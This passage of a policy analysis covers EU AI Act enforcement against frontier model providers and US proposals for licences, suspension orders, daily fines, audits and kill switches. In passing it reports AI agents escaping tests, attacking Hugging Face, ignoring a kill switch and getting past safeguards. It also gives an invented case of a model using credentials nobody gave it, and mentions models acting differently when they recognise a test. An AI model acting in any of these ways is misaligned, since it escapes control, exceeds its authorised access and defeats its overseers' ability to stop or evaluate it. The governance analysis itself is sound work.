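The Commission is able and willing to fine large technology companies, but it acts slowly. It opened its case against Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, in March 2024 and sent its preliminary findings in 2025 (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). It fined Google in July 2026, 28 months after opening the case. Appeals can take even longer. Engadget's *Europe hits Google with $1 billion fine for boxing-out rivals* reports that Google lost its last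 appeal against a 2017 fine in 2024, and against a 2018 fine in July 2026.

Engadget also reports that Google had 60 days to comply with the DMA decision or risk further penalties. *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes these penalties as daily fines. The Commission probably cannot make the same threat to a model provider.

A case about a missing training summary would be simple to decide in court. A case about whether a provider adequately reduced the risk of its agents escaping would be harder, because experts will disagree and there is also the dispute over models in testing.

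#### Commitments, interim measures and recall

The Commission cannot impose a binding commitment. A provider offers one to avoid a sanction, and will offer something substantial only if it fears that sanction. If it thinks a fine is unlikely and a recall impossible, it can offer little and wait.

Interim measures are fast, but their legal basis is doubtful and there is no express fine for disobeying them, so a provider has good reason to challenge them in court. A request under Article 93 to restrict the model is the more credible urgent threat.

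How credible a recall is depends heavily on the model. The Commission could far more easily justify withdrawing a week-old model with a proven ability to break into banks than one on which thousands of firms have relied for a year. If the provider refused, the Commission would also need national authorities to enforce the recall in Europe, and these were slow to organise. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing according to which only eight member states had told the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026. The deadline had been August 2025.

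Restricting one feature is a more credible threat than a full recall. If the Commission barred the bookkeeping model from logging in to servers, the provider would lose a valuable feature, but few customers would complain to the Commission.

### Staff and the first six months

The AI Office's staffing affects how likely a sanction is and how soon it comes, because the office needs people to find breaches and build cases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who put the office's staff at 145 in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. The Next Web reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. In November the office was still analysing the answers to its August requests.

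The Commission proposed 38 more employees for the new enforcement tasks. McNeil (2026), in the Associated Press report *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, describes the EU as already adding them, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and probably right. Pour Demain, which campaigns for strict enforcement, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030, according to Christoph. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

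The total may matter less than how the office uses it. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would make a sanction more likely for these providers and less likely for everybody else. This is reasonable if the main concern is large-scale harm, but it would do little for authors who complain about missing copyright policies at smaller firms. Outside experts can help with the science, but they can't open proceedings or defend a fine in court. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel has 60 members, and the office has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser.

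SaferAI was among the organisations behind a July 2026 open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to make full use of the Commission's powers over models with systemic risk. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed. Soares reports that the signatories argued companies would take the rules seriously only if the Commission punished the breaches that deserved it. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

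The argument is sound but incomplete. Providers are forming their expectations now, and an office that only asks questions until 2028 will find it harder to deter them later. But an early defeat would also shape those expectations. If the Commission's first fine concerned an escape from a test environment and the court held that the Act does not cover testing, every provider would learn the Act's limits. A case about a false answer or a missing training summary would impress the large companies less, but the Commission would probably win it.

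The first three months very probably passed with requests only, and the six months end in early February 2027.

### Washington and the Google fine

The best argument that fines are the Commission's most credible threat is that they don't take a model away from anybody. A bookkeeper in Lyon would not notice if her software's supplier paid the EU a €300 million fine. However, the Google case shows that people outside the fined company may still bear some of the cost.

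On 23 July 2026, ten days before its powers over model providers took effect, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on businesses in its app store. The US Trade Representative, the US government's chief trade negotiator, reacted the same day and saw the EU-US trade deal in danger, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

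CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that President Trump then accused the EU of robbing American companies and announced a trade investigation. The investigation would be under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices the US government finds unfair. According to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп пригрозил ЕС новыми пошлинами после миллиардного штрафа Google*, he demanded that the EU cancel the fines and promised substantial tariffs very soon. Tariffs would hit European exporters that have nothing to do with search engines, such as car and wine producers, and these exporters would complain to their governments and to the Commission.

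The EU did not seem very worried. The Ukrainian site iPress, summarising a Politico analysis, describes a strategy of playing for time. Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, said the Commission was avoiding anything legally binding and relying on dialogue. The US Supreme Court had struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and the Europeans hoped that the November elections would weaken him. The American trade office had not opened the investigation by then, but an official said it would soon. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan commentary that supports the campaign, reports that in mid-October the Washington group Public Policy Solutions was still running advertisements urging Trump to go ahead and to review federal contracts with European firms.

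Trump had made a similar threat in September 2025, when he attacked a multibillion-euro fine on Google and said that the American taxpayer "will not stand for it" (Africanews, 2025). The Commission fined Google again less than a year later.

The Commission will fine an American company under threat of tariffs, but it is less clear that it will fine one heavily. Engadget calculates that Google's €890 million fine is less than 1% of its $112.1 billion quarterly profit. The $112.1 billion is very probably revenue, in which case the fine equals less than a day's revenue. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of annual worldwide turnover. Fear of retaliation may have kept the fine down, but so may the Commission's wish to win in court, and nobody outside the Commission can easily tell which. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, thought the fine too small to change anything.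 She said people would dodge fares "if the fine were cheaper than the ticket", according to Keating in *EU issues rash of competition fines against US tech giants*.

AI cases might provoke less resistance than competition cases. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their most expensive models. Washington would find it awkward to call a European fine over the same attack pure discrimination, though it might do so anyway. Aviation authorities have an advantage because they can point to international standards that both the regulator's country and the airline's have accepted, and no comparable standards exist for frontier AI models.

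### Market access as a substitute for a licence

McNeil reports that Brussels can cut companies off from the EU market if they break the AI Act. On this view, a provider effectively has a licence, since it can earn money there only while the EU allows it. OpenAI quickly made corrections in Italy in 2023 when it wanted its Italian users back, which supports this view.

The comparison works best for a provider that hosts its own models, earns a large share of its turnover in the EU and can't easily replace its customers there. It works badly for companies like DeepSeek, which told the Italian authority that European law did not apply to it. Chinese developers that publish their weights are a growing part of the market. One of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and The Next Web reports that developers ranked it above leading American models in a blind coding test. Because the model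 has 2.8 trillion parameters, only firms with a lot of hardware can run it, so commercial copies should be easier to find than those of a small model, but Moonshot itself may have little to lose in Europe.

Providers can also threaten to leave. The Next Web points out that Europe has no developer that matches the leading American companies, and European firms would suffer if the best models were missing from their market. When an airline loses its certificate, rivals can take over at least some of its routes, but the Commission cannot find an equivalent as easily if a leading AI company withholds its next model from the EU.

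A provider would still be reluctant to give up a quarter of its sales, so its threat to leave is not very credible either. Both sides would lose from a break, which makes a negotiated outcome likely. With no licence to lose, the provider keeps selling while it negotiates, whereas an airline that has lost its certificate cannot fly.

### Would the Commission ever ban a popular model?

Authorities have interrupted popular services. Italy's measure in 2023 left the whole country without ChatGPT, and the US government's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its best model worldwide. Both interruptions lasted less than a month, and customers had alternatives. Sceptics say that no authority would take a model away from millions of people and thousands of firms. They are probably right about an established model with no close substitute, unless something terrible had already happened.

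Even an unlikely ban can influence a provider. In the example above, the provider of the bookkeeping model would save €150 million by doing without proper controls. A quarter of its €20 billion turnover comes from the EU, so six months without EU sales would cost it €2.5 billion in revenue, or €1.5 billion after the saving on computing power. A 10% chance of such a ban therefore means an expected loss of €150 million, equal to the saving from the breach. The threat has no effect, however, if the provider's managers are sure that the ban will never come.

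Aviation authorities seldom suspend the whole certificate of a large airline either, so one might ask what a licence adds. Suspensions could be rare because the threat works so well that airlines correct their faults in time, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, or because authorities do not dare to impose them. To tell which, one has to look at what happens to firms that fail to correct a fault. In aviation, small airlines lose their certificates, and large companies lose aircraft, routes or, like Boeing, permission to grow. A large airline therefore has good evidence that it will be penalised if it fails to correct a fault, even if it doubts that it will lose its whole certificate.

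The Commission has no such record with AI models yet. It could start by fining one of the companies that have neither published a training summary nor answered questions about it. That fine would pass all four tests and be politically easy. But OpenAI or Anthropic would learn little from it about whether the Commission would restrict a model that many European offices use.

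## Proposals for graded findings or a licence for frontier AI

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models cannot look up how serious the European Commission will consider a breach, or how much time they will have to correct it. The Commission could publish guidelines on both. Only legislators could create a licence that the Commission could suspend, and most proposals for such a licence come from the United States.

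### Grades and deadlines without a new law

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act, with an open-ended list of subjects. Since 2006, the Commission's guidelines on competition fines have started from up to 30% of the sales that the infringement affected, multiplied by the number of years it lasted. Guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

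The Commission could adopt the two levels of finding that aviation authorities use under ARO.GEN.350. Level 1 might cover breaches that expose people to a systemic risk now, along with false answers and refusals of access, which prevent the AI Office from judging the danger. Other breaches would be level 2. Article 101 supports such a scale because it requires the Commission to consider an infringement's gravity when it sets a fine. Article 101 also lets the Commission decide not to fine, so the Commission could promise in the guidelines that a provider that corrects a level 2 breach within three months will normally escape a fine.

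The table gives two invented findings, one at each level, for the provider of the bookkeeping model. The AI Office has no such form.

| | Illustration of a level 2 finding | Illustration of a level 1 finding |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The provider learned on 11 January 2027 that its model had entered a supplier's server with a customer's password. It reported this on 26 February. | In an evaluation in April 2027, the model used passwords that nobody had given it in 8 of 2,400 tasks. The provider knew of the behaviour and had not limited it. |
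| Duty | Report serious incidents without undue delay (Article 55) | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) |
| Reason for the grade | Late reports could let a danger spread. | Other firms' servers are at risk now. |
| Immediate step | None. The model stays on sale. | The provider blocks such log-ins for EU customers within 48 hours. |
| Correction | Cause and plan within one month, new procedure within three | Cause and plan within two weeks, repair within three months |
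| Closure | The AI Office checks the next three reports. | The model attempts no such log-in in 30,000 test tasks. |
| Missed deadline | The finding rises to level 1. | The Commission requests withdrawal from the EU market. |

The Commission could use Article 91 to ask why the report took 46 days, which would give it something close to a root-cause analysis. But no article provides for a formal finding that falls short of a fine, and Article 93(1)(a) does not cover Article 55, so a letter finding fault with the delay would only express the AI Office's opinion. A provider that thinks a fine unlikely could ignore the letter until lawmakers fill this gap.

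The level 1 finding has more legal support. Article 92 covers the evaluation, Article 93(1)(b) the block on log-ins, and Article 93(1)(c) the withdrawal. The escalation has the weakest legal basis, because guidelines can only announce that the Commission will normally take the next step. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate" when the deadline passed.

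If a model attempts no log-in in *n* independent tasks, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Repeating the 2,400 tasks without an attempt would therefore show only that the rate is below about 1 in 800, which is why 30,000 tasks are needed to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Both bounds assume that the test tasks resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

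The Commission could also write dated milestones into binding commitments. The provider might promise to block the log-ins by 30 April, scan all sessions by 31 May and let outside experts test the result by 30 June. Breaking a commitment is not punishable in itself, so the Commission would do better to request the same steps under Article 93(1)(b) as well. A provider that missed a milestone would then also have failed to comply with a requested measure. The Commission could wait until the last milestone to declare that there are "no further grounds for action", though a provider might object that Article 93 links the declaration to the commitments themselves.

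Article 93(1)(c) also allows narrow restrictions. The Commission could request that the provider block one capability, serve only customers whose identity it has checked, or offer the model through its own chatbot but not through its API. To avoid a worldwide shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026, the Commission could use the guidelines to ask providers of models with systemic risk to show in advance which features, countries and access routes they can switch off separately. The Act does not expressly require this, so the Commission would have to present it as part of the duty to reduce systemic risks.

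### Licensing proposals since 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft also proposed licences for the most capable models that month. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) discussed licences to release or even develop such models, but thought them justified only for the riskiest activities. Some of the group worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

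In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an independent licensing body. Developers of models like GPT-4 would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. These conditions resemble an airline's safety management system, but the framework had no procedure for suspending a licence.

Four senators proposed a more detailed plan in April 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office, described federal oversight of hardware, development and release, limited to the very largest models and to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Developers would need a licence to release a model, and the licence's tier would determine how widely they could share it. They could publish the weights of a low-risk model but might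 have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The four senators and a fifth colleague introduced the plan as a bill that December, but it did not become law.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would instead make federal testing compulsory. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied. On this wording, developers would have to take part in the tests but not necessarily pass them. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that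 advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the bill "an exciting step" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that its sponsors were still pressing for a vote a year later.

The proposal most like an air operator certificate (AOC) came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve each advanced model before release. Inspectors would have full access to systems, staff and facilities. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until the department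 wrote its rules. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. The reported penalties include nothing like the temporary suspension that an aviation authority can realistically threaten for ordinary faults.

China already requires a form of approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator, which had registered more than 300 services by early 2025. The checks mostly concern political and other prohibited content, so the system shows that an authority can process hundreds of applications but is weak evidence that one could judge whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

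### Objections to a licence

Licensing requires a standard that applicants can meet. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) doubted that regulators had the agreed technical standards or the expertise to license AI. The definitions are still unsettled. Scripps News describes superintelligence in the Sanders bill as AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could plan humanity's destruction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists other criteria, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. If that ability alone were enough to meet the definition, the bill would ban the models that broke into Hugging Face.

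A licence could start with what inspectors can already check, such as responsible managers, incident reports and access controls. That would answer the objection as it applies to the organisation, but it would not settle whether a particular model is safe enough to release. A licence based mainly on paperwork might also give customers too much confidence in the model.

Other critics fear that licences would protect the companies that already have them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such rules would concentrate power in a few firms. OpenAI and Microsoft's own requests for licensing did not reassure people who shared his view. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller firms, and most recent bills do. But if only three or four developers held licences, the regulator would hesitate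 to suspend any of them.

The two sides disagree most sharply over open models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing a model's weights as a release, which alarms developers who rely on freely available models. Its supporters can answer that nobody can recall published weights, so only a check before release works. Both points are sound. A licence requirement would effectively ban open release of any model judged too dangerous to publish, and it would not remove foreign models that people can already download.

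Firms might also move abroad, and whether that would help them avoid a licence depends on whether it covers selling or developing a model. The EU requires foreign airlines to get an authorisation before they fly to Europe, so an airline gains nothing by moving its head office. A licence to sell AI models could work the same way. A charter for development, as in the Sanders bill, would be easier to avoid by training elsewhere. A national licence also cannot stop Chinese development, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, describes AI as a race with China.

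### Suspension without a licence

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward in July 2026, would let the US government suspend a model without a licensing system. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and involves help with weapons, a serious crime by a poorly supervised model, or a model escaping control.

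A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to correct the fault first. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, which Article 93 of the AI Act does not require. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

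The main weakness is the high threshold for government action. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers would have to report many incidents that caused no harm, while the government could act only on very large dangers. The bookkeeping model's log-ins would probably not meet that threshold.

Anthropic, whose models the government had restricted in June, circulated a draft bill in the autumn with a similar threshold but a different procedure. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could stop a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a clear threshold and a role for a judge, because a government could otherwise shut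 down models whose output it dislikes. It accepts that such safeguards may slow the response to an emergency. Much like US aviation law on emergency orders, the FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and justify itself within a short time. That seems the better compromise when a model is already attacking other systems, provided the hearing is quick.

### Daily penalties

Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim, all Democrats, want to enforce binding standards with daily fines. Their bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the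 board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the bill to 24 September and gives a maximum penalty of $250,000 per violation per day. The penalty figure is less certain than the other terms, which Roll Call reported from the Senate. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected that it would give the board and the department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for independent judges. The bill did not yet have a number.

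Other proposals use daily penalties too:

| Proposal | What the penalty punishes | Per day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz, Warner and Kim, September 2026 | Breaking the bill's rules | Up to $250,000 per violation | Up to $7.5 million |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, July 2026 | Selling a model without first giving the National Security Agency access | At least $100,000 | At least $3 million |
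| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Refusing to take part in testing, or releasing a model anyway | At least $1 million | At least $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Breaking the reporting and audit rules | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disobeying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation | Up to $300 million |

For a company that sells $20 billion a year, $250,000 is less than seven minutes of sales. The maximum penalty for disobeying an emergency order is 18% of a day's sales. The EU's periodic penalty payments for AI systems are limited to 5% but, unlike the American sums, grow with the company. Several violations at once would increase the American penalties.

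Warner's July bill also has something like a correction period. The Attorney General would have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply before seeking the penalty, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

### A duty to be able to shut a model down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

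A shutdown duty would make a suspension easier to carry out, but only if the mechanism works. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch, got past several safeguards and kept running until people intervened. Regulators would therefore need to watch a shutdown exercise, much as aviation inspectors watch demonstration flights.

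The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function but has no equivalent requirement for GPAI models. After an evaluation that raised serious concern, the Commission could request a shutdown exercise as a mitigation measure under Article 93(1)(b).

### Independent audits

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds would need an independent audit every year. The largest would also have to employ a government-licensed auditor to assess their risks continuously. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Auditors who depend on the companies they examine may be reluctant to report such a risk. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report each year on whether auditors remain independent. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as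 the payment did not depend on the result.

New York lawmakers have proposed a state version. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes RAISE Act 2.0, which would extend the state's RAISE Act to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. A senior officer would also have to sign filings, a role a little like that of an airline's accountable manager. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

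California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to commission an audit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups SB 53 with the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It could therefore block New York's audit rule while creating a federal one.

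### The debate in late 2026

In September, talks between Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar looked like the best chance of a federal law. The senators discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, government auditors and a role for federal courts in blocking releases, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had already told the Senate that voluntary promises were not enough. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory audits and freedom for states to go further.

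The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Bills lapse if the old Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of these proposals will have to reintroduce them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be in the new House. Maria Cantwell, who may again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that the riskiest models be independently audited before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

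In December there was no consensus on which ideas should go into a law, or on whether it should override state rules, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. The leading proposals included federal standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports and kill switches, but not licences. Trump could also veto a bill, and the Democrats, who will have 56 of the 100 senators, would need 11 Republicans to override him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats won full control of six more states in November.
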